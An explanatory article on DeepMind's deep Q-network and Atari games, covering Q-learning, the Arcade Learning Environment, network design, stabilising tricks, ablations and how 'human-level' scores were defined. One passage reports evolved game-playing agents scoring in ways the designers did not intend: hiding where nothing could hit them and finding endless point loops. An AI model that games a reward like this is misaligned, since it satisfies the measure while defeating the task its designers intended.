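# Deep Q-networks and Atari games: what learning from raw pixels showed about generic learning

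## What were the Atari experiments meant to test?

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a computer program that learns to play video games by trial and error, using the picture on the screen and the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), from the London company DeepMind, introduced it and described a network that had learned seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Two years later the company, by then part of Google, reported results on 49 games in *Nature*. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) presented the program to the public as the first general-purpose learning agent of its kind. Atari games were a convenient way to test the wider claim that one design, with little built-in knowledge of any particular task, could learn many tasks from experience. Critics asked how far DeepMind had fitted the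 design to the games, and why the program needed weeks of play to learn what people pick up in minutes.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards without being shown the right answers. In the game Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up into a wall of coloured bricks. Each brick destroyed earns points that depend on its colour, and a player who misses the ball loses one of five lives. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, the current reference entry for the game, lists four possible moves: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), go right and go left.

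The agent is the program that plays. Its situation, which researchers usually call the state, consists of the positions of the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks, and the ball's direction. An action is one of the four moves, and the reward is the change in the score that follows it. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. Learning means improving the policy until the agent collects as much reward as possible.

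Two things make this hard. Points arrive when the ball strikes a brick, by which time the paddle movement that sent it there is some way in the past, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions deserves the credit. The usual approach is to judge an action by all the reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number a little below 1. If γ is 0.99, a point that arrives fifty decisions later is worth about 0.6 of a point now. The other difficulty is that an agent cannot learn from a reward it never reaches. Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, give the example of Freeway, in which a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road and is pushed back whenever a car hits it. An agent that starts by moving at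 random will rarely press "up" often enough to score at all.

### Neural networks

A neural network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds them up, applies a simple rule such as turning negative totals into zero, and passes the result on. The last layer produces the output, which might be the name of an object in a photograph or an estimate of how good each joystick move is. Training starts from random weights. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error in the output, and the program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over many examples determines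 what the units in the middle layers respond to, which nobody decides in advance.

A convolutional network is a neural network adapted to images. In an ordinary layer, every unit connects to every pixel. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, so a single unit would need 33,600 weights even for a grey picture. A convolutional unit covers only a small patch, say 8 pixels by 8, which takes 64 weights, and the network applies the same 64 weights (a filter) at many positions across the image. If a filter comes to respond to a ball in the top left corner, it will also respond to one in the bottom right without further training. Reusing the weights assumes that a pattern is worth detecting in the same way wherever it appears. This is true of most pictures and isn't specific to Breakout, but it is still knowledge that the designer supplied and the network did not have to learn.

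### What "generic" meant

A generic learner, as the term is used here, is a learning system with so little built-in knowledge of a particular task that researchers can apply the same design to many tasks. The term describes the design and not the trained player, because DeepMind started a fresh network from random weights for every game, and a network that had mastered Breakout had learned nothing about Pong. DeepMind said it kept the network's shape, the learning procedure and the hyperparameters the same across games. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose and the program does not learn. From the game, the network received the video picture, the reward, a signal that play had ended and the list of available actions. Mnih and colleagues wrote that it learned from these "just as a human player would".

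Kumaran and Hassabis, both at DeepMind, raised the obvious objection to that last point. They remarked that people new to Breakout play well quite soon because they already know how to bounce a ball off a wall. They asked how anyone, or anything, could learn the game without such knowledge.

The idea of starting from almost nothing is much older than the Atari experiments. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that it would be easier to build a child-machine and educate it than to program an adult mind, and he compared a young mind to a new notebook with nearly all its pages blank. The cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) disagree with this proposal in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They argue that infants already have "start-up software", such as the expectation that objects are solid and go on existing, and that this makes later learning fast. They leave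 open whether these expectations are inborn or learned very early, since either way a child has them long before playing a video game.

The Atari experiments were meant to test how much a program with little built-in knowledge can learn from experience alone, and how much it must be given before it starts. Success on a single game may only show that the design happens to suit that game. If the researchers adjusted the design until it did well on a game, some of what looks like learning came from them. A fair test needs many games, including some that the researchers did not use while designing the program.

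### The Arcade Learning Environment

A group based mostly at the University of Alberta built the software that made such a test possible, and described it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). The group was unhappy with how their field measured general ability. Researchers tended to try their methods on a few small problems devised by other researchers, and a method could easily come to fit those problems without anyone noticing. The Alberta group wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to resemble something a person might face, and created by people with no stake in the outcome. Atari games met these conditions because programmers had written more than 500 of them for the console, across many genres, to entertain human players.

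The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) wraps an existing emulator, a program that imitates the old console on a modern computer, and turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent sends a joystick command, and the software returns the next screen, the reward (normally the change in the score) and whether the game is over. Each screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with a palette of 128 colours, and the console produces 60 screens a second. The agent has at most 18 actions, since each of the nine joystick positions can be used with or without the single button pressed. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the normal speed.

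Bellemare and colleagues also proposed a way to use the Arcade Learning Environment. Machine learning programs should be tested on examples they were not trained on, and the group extended this rule to whole games. They recommended that researchers settle their design and hyperparameters on a small set of games, then run the finished method on games they had not used, ideally once, with no changes afterwards. They tuned their own methods on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 suitable titles.

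One of their own methods, DISCO, showed why the rule was needed. It tried to find the objects on the screen, sort them into classes and track their positions and speeds. It did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones. Across all the games, a much cruder method from the same study beat it 48 times and lost to it five times. If the group had reported only the five tuning games, DISCO would have looked like a sound general method.

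Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed the field in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* and found that some groups had broken this rule by choosing their settings on the entire suite of games, and that some had even chosen them game by game. They repeated the original advice and pointed out that, with only 60 games in the standard set, a method could come to fit those particular games.

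### The players before DQN

Before 2013, programs that learned to play Atari games usually described the screen with a long list of hand-designed features. They estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of those features, and learned only the weights.

The simplest feature list in the Alberta study was called Basic. The program first removed the background, which it had worked out beforehand from 18,000 sample screens. It then divided the picture into 16 by 14 tiles and recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each tile, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. As Mnih and colleagues observed, many Atari games draw each type of object in its own colour, so a separate channel for each colour comes close to a separate map for each type of object. The designers had therefore solved much of the problem of seeing before learning began. A richer list, BASS, cut the palette to eight colours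 and added every pair of features, about 1.6 million combinations. The weighted sum could then take account of, say, a green player standing near a red object worth collecting.

*Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2012) went further towards learned features. Its program learned to predict which parts of the screen responded to the joystick, used this to estimate where the player's character was, and combined that location with the Basic features. The program still assumed that each game has a character that moves smoothly, and its training used at least two minutes of human play from each game.

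These learners beat simple baselines, such as random play or holding down one button, on 40 of 55 games. On each of the five games that the Alberta group singled out, at least one of them outscored a beginner who had never played Atari. But the beginner was a weak player, averaging 156 points in Seaquest, where the expert in DeepMind's 2013 comparison scored 28,010. In Breakout the linear learners scored 5 or 6 points, compared with about 1 for random play and 31 for the expert, and in Pong they lost almost as heavily as a random player.

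Computers could, in principle, play the games well. When the Alberta group let a search program try out moves in the emulator itself and look ahead, the program scored 290,700 in Asterix, compared with 987 for the best learner. But it took about 15 seconds to choose each move, and it had a perfect copy of the game to consult. A 2008 program by Diuk, Cohen and Littman was at the opposite extreme from a generic learner. The researchers had given it a detector designed specifically for the objects in Pitfall, which left it very little to learn, and it found the best way to play a restricted version of the game within a single episode.

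Hausknecht and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, instead evolved neural networks to play the games. For each game they kept a population of 100 networks, let each play one episode, used the scores to decide which would have offspring, and repeated this for 150 generations. Some networks received the positions of objects that the researchers had identified by hand, and some received a coarse version of the screen, again with a channel for each colour. A further group received only random noise, which was the same in every game.

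The networks that received noise did about as well as the linear learners, and far better than random play. This was possible because the console has no source of randomness, and the ALE of that time reproduced its behavior exactly. Every game began in the same state, and the same moves always led to the same result, so a network could do well by finding a fixed sequence of moves that happened to work. Networks that received object positions did significantly better than those that received noise, which suggests they had learned something about the games. Networks working from the screen had an advantage over noise that was not statistically significant.

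Evolution also produced players that scored in ways the games' designers had not intended. In Beam Rider, one player sat between the lanes, where nothing could hit it. In Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull, players found loops that would have earned points forever if the researchers had not stopped each game after 50,000 frames. A video that UT Austin put online shows the Elevator Action player touching enemy bullets and even starting to die, without dying.

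### Why pixels mattered

A network that learned its own features from the screen looked like a real advance. Earlier programs had started with colours already sorted or objects already labelled, but this network would have to learn that there was a ball and that the ball mattered. A designer could also move it to a new game without first working out what the objects in that game looked like. There was a recent precedent in image recognition, where convolutional networks trained directly on photographs had overtaken systems that relied on hand-made features.

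Few people who worked on games expected neural networks to succeed there as they had in image recognition. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning, recalls that his colleagues widely thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that a series of master's theses by stubborn students had seemed to confirm this. The doubts had some basis. Some twenty years before, the backgammon program TD-Gammon had used a neural network with reinforcement learning to reach the level of the best human players, but attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers had gone less well. Theorists had also shown that such combinations could become unstable, with the network's estimates moving far from any sensible value. Image recognition had benefited from large collections of labelled pictures, whereas a game supplies only a score, often late. Successive screens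 in a game are also nearly identical, and the screens a player meets change as its play improves.

It is less clear than it seemed in 2013 how much of the later success was due to learning the features. By 2016 Liang, Machado and others had designed a better set of features by hand, and Machado and colleagues report that a linear learner using them performed comparably to DQN on several games. The deep network removed the work of designing features, but Machado and colleagues note that it needed an effective architecture and learning algorithm instead, and people had to design those too.

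## How does a deep Q-network learn a game from pixels and a score?

Mnih and colleagues published a first version of DQN in 2013. By 2015 they had enlarged the network, lengthened the training and changed the learning rule, and "DQN" usually refers to this later design. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe it in full in their 2015 *Nature* paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Both versions build on Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989 and which applies, in principle, to any task with situations, actions and rewards.

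### Q-values and the Bellman equation

A Q-value is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation and plays as well as possible afterwards. Researchers write it Q*(s, a), where s is the situation, a is the action, and the star stands for the best possible play after that action. An agent that knew every Q-value would not need to plan, because it could always take the action with the highest value.

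Mnih and colleagues show the values a trained network gave each move during a rally in Pong. While the ball was still some way off, every move had a value of about 0.7. Once the paddle had to start moving up to meet the ball, "up" kept its high value and "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the point. As the ball reached the opponent's edge of the screen, all the values approached 1, the reward for winning the point.

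The discount, γ, determines how far ahead these values reach, and DeepMind set it at 0.99 per decision. Each decision lasts four frames, so the agent makes 15 a second. A reward 100 decisions away (just under seven seconds) counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of its full value. A reward half a minute away counts for about 1%. DQN can still learn long routines if points arrive along the way, but it gives almost no value to a move that earns points only a minute later.

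Nobody gives the agent these values, so it has to estimate them. It can do so because Q-values obey a rule called the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward that follows the action, s′ is the situation that results, a′ is any action the agent could take there, and "max" is the highest value among those actions. E is the average over what the game may do next. So the value of a move is its immediate reward plus 0.99 times the value of the best move available afterwards.

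Q-learning turns the equation into a procedure. The agent makes a move, observes r and s′, calculates the right-hand side from its current estimates, and shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards the result. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the agent uses one estimate to correct another. The estimates can still improve because each correction also includes the reward the agent observed. If the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for each situation and action, and keeps trying them all, the estimates converge on the true values.

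A table is impractical for Atari. Machado (2025), in *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, a lecture course at the University of Alberta, estimates that Breakout has between 10⁹ and 10¹¹ situations, and a table covering them could take up 400 gigabytes. The entries would also be independent, so experience with the ball in one place would teach the agent nothing about the ball one pixel to the left. DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network. The network's estimate, Q(s, a; θ), depends on its weights, θ, and changing the weights to improve one estimate also changes the estimates for similar situations. The agent needs this effect to learn from a feasible amount of play, but it also caused much of the trouble that DeepMind had to fix.

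### From the screen to a list of values

The program prepares each picture before the network receives it. The console can draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games show certain objects on even frames and others on odd frames, which makes the picture flicker. To remove the flicker, the program takes the higher value of each pixel from the current frame and the one before it. It then keeps only the brightness and shrinks the image from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84.

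A single still image does not show which way a ball is moving, so the program stacks the four most recent images. Because the agent looks only at every fourth frame, the stack covers about a fifth of a second. These 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers are the network's only input. The 2013 version prepared the images slightly differently. It shrank each one to 110 by 84 and cropped it to a square around the playing area. Machado notes that researchers rarely feed truly raw inputs to a network, although people often describe DQN as learning from raw pixels.

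Three convolutional layers process the stack. Each applies a set of filters at regular steps across its input, then sets negative values to zero. Every output of the last convolutional layer connects to each of 512 units, which connect to the output units, one for each action the game allows. The weights in the table below include one added constant for each filter or unit.

| Layer | Design | Output | Weights |
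| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters, 8 × 8, in steps of 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters, 4 × 4, in steps of 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters, 3 × 3, in steps of 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Hidden layer | 512 units, each with 3,136 inputs | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | one unit per action (here 18) | 18 | 9,234 |

The network has 1,693,362 weights, about 95% of them in the hidden layer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) gives a rougher figure of 1.5 million. The 2013 network had only two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and 256 hidden units, for a total of about 0.68 million weights.

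Some earlier designs took the action as an input alongside the picture, so the program had to run the network once for every move. A deep Q-network has one output per action, so a single run gives all the values. The game supplies only the number of actions, between 4 and 18, and the network has to learn during training which output means "left" and which means "fire".

Mnih and colleagues used a technique called t-SNE to see what the hidden layer had learned in Space Invaders. It draws a flat map in which similar lists of numbers, here the layer's outputs for each screen, lie close together. Screens that looked alike usually landed near each other, as did some that looked different but had similar expected rewards. For instance, the player's orange bunkers matter little near the end of a level, and the map placed late screens with and without them together.

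### One update, with numbers

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For each remembered move, the program works out a target, y:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

and then the loss, L:

L(θ) = average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed from estimates. The symbol θ stands for the weights being trained, and θ⁻ for the weights of the target network, an older copy of the same network. The loss is an average over a batch of 32 remembered moves. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, which means bringing the network's predictions closer to the targets.

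Suppose the agent moves right in Breakout, the ball hits a brick, and the reward is 1. In the next situation, the target network gives the four possible moves values of 9.1, 9.4, 10.0 and 8.7. The highest is 10.0, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10.0 = 10.9. If the current network predicts 10.2 for moving right, the error is 0.7, which adds 0.49 to the sum of squares.

The program then changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the weight's influence on the prediction:

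change in θ = α × (y − Q(s, a; θ)) × ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The learning rate, α, is 0.00025, and ∇Q (the gradient) lists how fast the prediction would rise as each weight increased. If a small increase in some weight raised the prediction by twice that amount, the weight would go up by 0.00025 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.00035. DeepMind used a variant, RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. The formula treats the target as a fixed number, although a network produced it too.

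If the game ended with this move, the target is the reward alone, since nothing follows. During training, DeepMind also treated the loss of a life as the end of the game. This matters a good deal in Breakout, where missing the ball does not lower the score. Under this rule, a miss cuts off all future reward, so the target for the move that loses the life drops to 0. This gives the agent a clear signal that missing is bad, but it requires another piece of information beyond the picture and the score.

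Repeated updates also let the network learn from delayed rewards. When a brick breaks, the value of the last move before the hit goes up. That raises the target for the move before it, and so on backwards, until some of the credit reaches the paddle movement that sent the ball toward the brick. Mnih and colleagues show this in a trained Breakout player. The highest value among its available moves was about 17 while it was clearing the lowest bricks, and rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through to the top of the wall, in anticipation of the many bricks the ball would hit there.

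### Playing and learning at the same time

Training on a game repeats the same loop:

1. The program prepares the last four images and runs them through the network, which gives a value for every action.
2. It picks the action with the highest value or, with a probability written ε (epsilon), a random one, and holds that action for four frames.
3. It stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation together in a memory that holds the latest million such moments.
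4. After every fourth decision it draws 32 moments at random from the memory, computes their targets and adjusts the weights.
5. At longer intervals it copies the current weights into the target network.

The agent takes random actions because if it always followed its own estimates, it might never find out that it had undervalued a move. At the start the weights are random and the estimates worthless, so ε is 1 and every move is random. Machado notes that the weights do not change until the program has collected 50,000 frames of random play. Over the first million decisions, about 18 hours of play, ε falls steadily to 0.1, where it stays for the rest of training. This is a crude way to explore, since each random choice is independent of the last. With 18 actions to choose from, random play produces any particular run of five commands, which lasts only a third of a second, about once in 1.9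 million attempts.

The *Nature* paper gives the length of training as 50 million frames, or around 38 days of play. These figures match only if "frame" means a decision by the agent, because 50 million decisions take 200 million frames of the console's video. Machado calculates that the agent makes 12.5 million updates, each using 32 moments, so the program uses an average moment about eight times. Training took van Hasselt and colleagues about a week per game on one graphics processor.

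DQN is model-free, meaning that it does not learn to predict the next screen or reward and does not plan by simulating what might happen. Machado suggests that the distinction between model-free and model-based learning is less sharp than it looks, because a large store of past experience can serve as a kind of model, though one that can only repeat what has already happened.

### Why the estimates can run away

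Q-learning may never converge when a neural network replaces the table. In a Duke University lecture, *DQN and Atari Games*, Parr (2025) recalls attempts to follow TD-Gammon in which the weights went to infinity.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an estimator has only one weight, w. It gives a certain move in situation A the value w, and it gives the best-looking move in situation B, which comes next, the value 2w. Neither move ever earns anything, so both true values are 0, but w starts at 1. The target for the move in A is then 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and the update raises w towards it. This also raises the value in B, by twice as much, so the next target is further away than the last. With a step size of 0.1, w passes 11,000 after 100 updates.

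Making the move in B would correct this, because the agent would get no reward, the target would be 0, and each such update would cut w by 40%. But the target for A is calculated as if the agent will make the best-looking move in B, even if it never does. If the training data contain few examples of that move, few updates bring w back down.

The example combines the three elements of what reinforcement learning researchers call the "deadly triad": function approximation, in which estimates for different situations share weights; bootstrapping; and off-policy learning, in which the data come from a different way of playing than the one the agent is learning about. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course, points out that this combination can make Q-learning diverge even when the estimator is a simple weighted sum.

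Mnih and colleagues describe further problems specific to learning while playing. Because successive moments are so alike, an agent that trains on them in order sees only a narrow slice of the game at a time. Small changes in its estimates can also abruptly change how it plays, and therefore the data it trains on. If moving left looks best, for example, the agent trains mostly on what it meets on the left of the screen, until moving right looks slightly better and the data suddenly change. The agent can get stuck playing poorly, or its estimates can diverge.

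### Replay, frozen targets and clipping

Experience replay means training on random samples from a store of past play. A batch of 32 moments may come from 32 different games spread over the last 18 hours, so they have little in common, and a sudden change in the agent's behaviour changes the mixture only gradually. The network also trains on each moment several times. Long-Ji Lin had applied the idea to robots in the early 1990s. Kumaran and Hassabis call it neurobiologically inspired and compare it with the way the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, reactivates recent experiences during rest.

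Replay has drawbacks. The stored moments come from older and usually worse versions of the agent, so learning from them is off-policy. Q-learning suits replay because its target does not depend on what the agent did next, but off-policy learning is one of the ingredients of the deadly triad, and replay adds to it. The program picks moments uniformly at random, so a rare success is no more likely to be picked than an uneventful second of play, and both are eventually overwritten. Machado warns that results depend heavily on the size of the memory, and finds it odd that the agent doesn't learn at once from what it has just seen.

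The target network keeps the targets from moving every time the estimates do. In the example with A and B, a frozen copy would hold the target at 1.98 while w climbed to that value and stopped. The next copy would raise the target to 3.92, and w would start to climb again. The target network therefore slows the runaway without removing its cause, which gives other updates time to correct the error. *Nature*'s description leaves some doubt about how long the copy stays frozen. Van Hasselt and colleagues put the interval at 10,000 steps, which is 11 minutes of play if a step is a decision and 44 minutes if it is an update.

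The delay also slows learning, because credit for a reward passes backwards through the targets. While the copy is frozen, credit can move back only one decision, except where the network's spillover carries it further. The 2013 version had no frozen copy. Its published loss formula used older weights for the target, but its published algorithm used the current ones. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) notes that experiments strongly support using a frozen copy, but that the usual theory does not fully explain why it works, even when the estimator is linear.

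Scores in Video Pinball run to tens of thousands, while a game of Pong ends at 21 points. During training, DeepMind counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1. This clipping keeps the numbers within a range that one learning rate can handle. No true Q-value can then exceed 100, the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every decision forever. The drawback is that large and small rewards count the same, so in Breakout DQN gets no more reward for hitting the most valuable bricks than the least valuable.

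The program also clips errors to between −1 and 1. The error of 0.7 in the earlier example stays as it is, but if the target had been 10.9 and the prediction 7, the error of 3.9 would have counted as 1. Without the limit, one very bad prediction could change the weights so much that many good ones could not undo the damage.

### What happened when DeepMind removed the parts

Mnih and colleagues tested these explanations with ablations, experiments that switch off parts of the system. They trained the network on five games, with and without replay and with and without the target network. In a separate comparison, they replaced the deep network with a single linear layer and kept both replay and the target network. Brunskill and Parr both reproduce the average scores, and their figures agree to within a point where they overlap.

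| Game | Linear layer, replay and target network | Deep network alone | Deep network, target network only | Deep network, replay only | Deep network, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

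DeepMind trained these agents for less time than those in its main experiment, so the scores are useful for comparing the columns but don't measure how well DQN plays. The deep network alone learned very little, scoring 1,453 in River Raid, where random play gets about 1,340. Replay made the largest difference in four of the games and accounts for most of the result in Breakout. The exception is Seaquest, where the target network alone did better than replay alone, and neither came near the score of the two together.

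The full system scored highest in every game, and in River Raid and Seaquest it was far ahead of any partial version. Brunskill comments that a deep network sometimes did worse than a linear one, and the deep network alone did score lower in three games. But the linear one had replay and a target network, so that comparison changes several things at once. The fair comparison is between the first column and the last, where the deep network scored about three times as high in River Raid and more than a hundred times as high in Breakout, with the other games in between.

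Five games provide limited evidence, and DeepMind had used three of them (Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders), among others, to choose settings for the full system. A version without replay might have done somewhat better with its own settings, but they would be very unlikely to close the gap between scores of 10 and 317.

### How much of the recipe was necessary?

Soon after the *Nature* paper, van Hasselt and colleagues found a weakness in the target. The "max" picks the highest of several estimates, and the highest estimate is often one that happens to be too high. If 18 moves are equally good, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the highest one will be about 0.9 too high on average. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier situations. DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates shot up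 during training.

Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the best next move and the target network to estimate that move's value. A move that one network overrates by chance is then less likely to end up with an inflated value. With DQN's other settings unchanged, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human tester's. Learning also became much steadier, and van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation had caused the instability they saw, which others might have blamed on off-policy learning with shared weights.

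Later work also cast doubt on whether DQN needed replay and the target network. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) traced the instability to two sources, off-policy data and the network's nonlinearity, and showed that either can be enough to make learning fail. They proved that, under certain assumptions, learning converges if the network uses layer normalisation and large weights are penalised. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside each layer to a standard range.

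Their program, PQN, has neither a replay memory nor a target network. It plays many copies of a game at once, so that each batch of data is varied, and learns from the moves as it makes them. According to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), its targets also draw on rewards from several later steps, while DQN's use only the next reward. On Atari, PQN was competitive with Rainbow, a more complicated descendant of DQN, and took up to 50 times less computing time to train than traditional DQN. Gallici and colleagues do not claim a similar reduction in the amount of play.

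## What did the results show, and what did "human-level" mean?

DeepMind's first test, in 2013, covered seven games. Mnih and colleagues compared DQN's average score on each game with random play, with earlier learning programs, and with a human expert who had played each game for about two hours. DQN scored higher than the linear learners in all seven games. It beat the evolved networks from Texas in six, although the best of those networks received object positions from a hand-made detector. The exception was Space Invaders, where the best evolved player scored 1,720 and DQN reached 1,075 in its best game. DQN scored higher than the human expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, and lower at the other four games.

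### A common scale for different games

Raw scores differ too much between games to compare directly, so DeepMind later put every game on one scale, which Kumaran and Hassabis give as:

human-normalised score = 100 × (DQN's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

On this scale, random play is 0% and the reference human is 100%. In Breakout in 2013, random play scored 1.2, the human expert 31 and DQN 168. DQN beat random play by 166.8 points and the expert beat it by 29.8, so DQN's score on the scale is 166.8 ÷ 29.8, or 560%. In Seaquest, random play scored 110, the expert 28,010 and DQN 1,705. DQN beat random play by 1,595 points and the expert beat it by 27,900, so DQN got 5.7%.

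The table applies the same sum to all seven games.

| Game | Random play | Best linear learner | Best evolved player | DQN | Human expert | DQN, human-normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 3,616 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 52 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 106 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 19 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
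| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,800 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 920 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 1,720 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |

Mnih and colleagues described DQN as close to human performance in Beam Rider, which is generous for a score of 53%. The scale also has no upper limit, so one very good game can dominate an average. The last column has a mean of 143% but a median of 53%, and more than half of the mean comes from Breakout.

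### Forty-nine games in 2015

For the *Nature* paper, DeepMind trained the enlarged network on 49 games and took the human scores from a professional games tester. Each trained network played its game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time. DQN outscored the best earlier learners in the comparison, which were linear, on 43 of the 49 games. It reached at least 75% on the human-normalised scale on 29 games, which DeepMind described as a level "comparable to that of a professional human games tester".

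The results varied widely from game to game. DQN averaged 401 points in Breakout, or 1,327%, but scored 13% in Ms. Pac-Man, 6% in Frostbite, less than 3% in Private Eye and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind chose the 75% threshold itself. H.E.R.O. only just passed it, at 76%, and a 100% threshold would have cut the count from 29 games to 23, fewer than half.

The highest percentage, 2,539% in Video Pinball, is also the most misleading. The tester scored 17,298 and random play scored 16,257. Dividing by that small gap made DQN's percentage huge, although its 42,684 points were only about two and a half times the tester's score.

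### What the networks had learned

DeepMind's best-known example comes from Breakout. A training video shows the player after 100, 200, 400 and 600 games. By the end, it digs a tunnel through one side of the wall and sends the ball up through it, so that the ball bounces around above the bricks and clears many of them without help from the paddle. The player learned this strategy without being programmed to use it. This shows what Q-learning can do when points come often. Ordinary play eventually breaks through the wall, and the many points that follow let the network learn which moves opened the gap.

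Mnih and colleagues showed something similar in Seaquest, a submarine game, in 2013. The predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked as the player's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell once the enemy was gone. So the network had learned to expect points from a visible target, even in a game where it reached only 6% of the expert's level.

In Space Invaders, DeepMind coloured its two-dimensional map of the hidden layer by predicted value. Screens full of enemy ships had high values, and so did screens with almost no ships left, because clearing the last few brings on a new, full screen. Half-cleared screens had lower values. DeepMind also ran half an hour of human play through the network, and the resulting points fell into much the same clusters as those from two hours of the network's own play. DeepMind took this to mean that what the network had learned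 also applied to situations that other players reach. The evidence for that is fairly thin, because it comes from one game and similar clusters do not show that the network would have played well from the human's positions.

### Why DQN scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through the rooms of an underground pyramid. The player scores the first points by collecting a key in the opening room. To reach it, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and from there to a ledge, go down another ladder, get past a rolling skull and climb up to the key. The explorer loses a life and starts again after a bad fall or touching the skull.

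DQN begins with random moves, which almost never reach the key. The chance of producing one particular run of 20 commands is about 1 in 10²⁵. Many different runs lead to the key, so the true odds are much better, but still very low. Without the key, every reward in the memory is 0, so the updates have nothing to pass back to earlier positions, and the network can't learn that standing on the rope is better than standing at the start.

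Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) put Private Eye, Pitfall! and Venture in the same group in *Agent57*. In such games, an agent may need hundreds of actions to get its first positive reward, and it has to keep exploring without that feedback.

Other games give rewards long after the actions that earned them. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The game reports the result only at the end, so an agent has to connect an early mistake with a worse final score. DQN's discount makes this very hard, because it gives almost no weight to a result so far ahead. Mnih and colleagues attributed the poor results in Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to a milder form of the same problem, since good play in those games needs a strategy that extends over a long time.

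### The human tester

The human scores in the 2015 comparison came from one tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each. DeepMind averaged the scores. The tester used the same emulator at normal speed and could not pause, save or reload. The sound was off so that the tester and the network both had only the picture. DeepMind limited the random player to ten actions a second, about as fast as a person can press the button.

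These conditions made the test fair in some respects, but they also kept the human score low. Two hours of practice is not long for a difficult game, and the five-minute limit cut off anyone who could survive longer. The network had practised for the equivalent of 38 days, so the comparison shows how well each played after practice, not how fast either learned. With only one tester, the results also don't show how much people differ. Bellemare and colleagues had considered including human players in their own reference scores, but warned that human scores raise other problems. They instead used 37 simple programs, which played at random, held down a single button, or held one down while making occasional random moves.

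Later researchers disagree about what kind of player the tester was. DeepMind called the tester "professional". *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) calls scores of this kind "expert", to distinguish them from naive players' scores, and counts 100%, not 75%, as human-level. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the same reference a "beginner" baseline.

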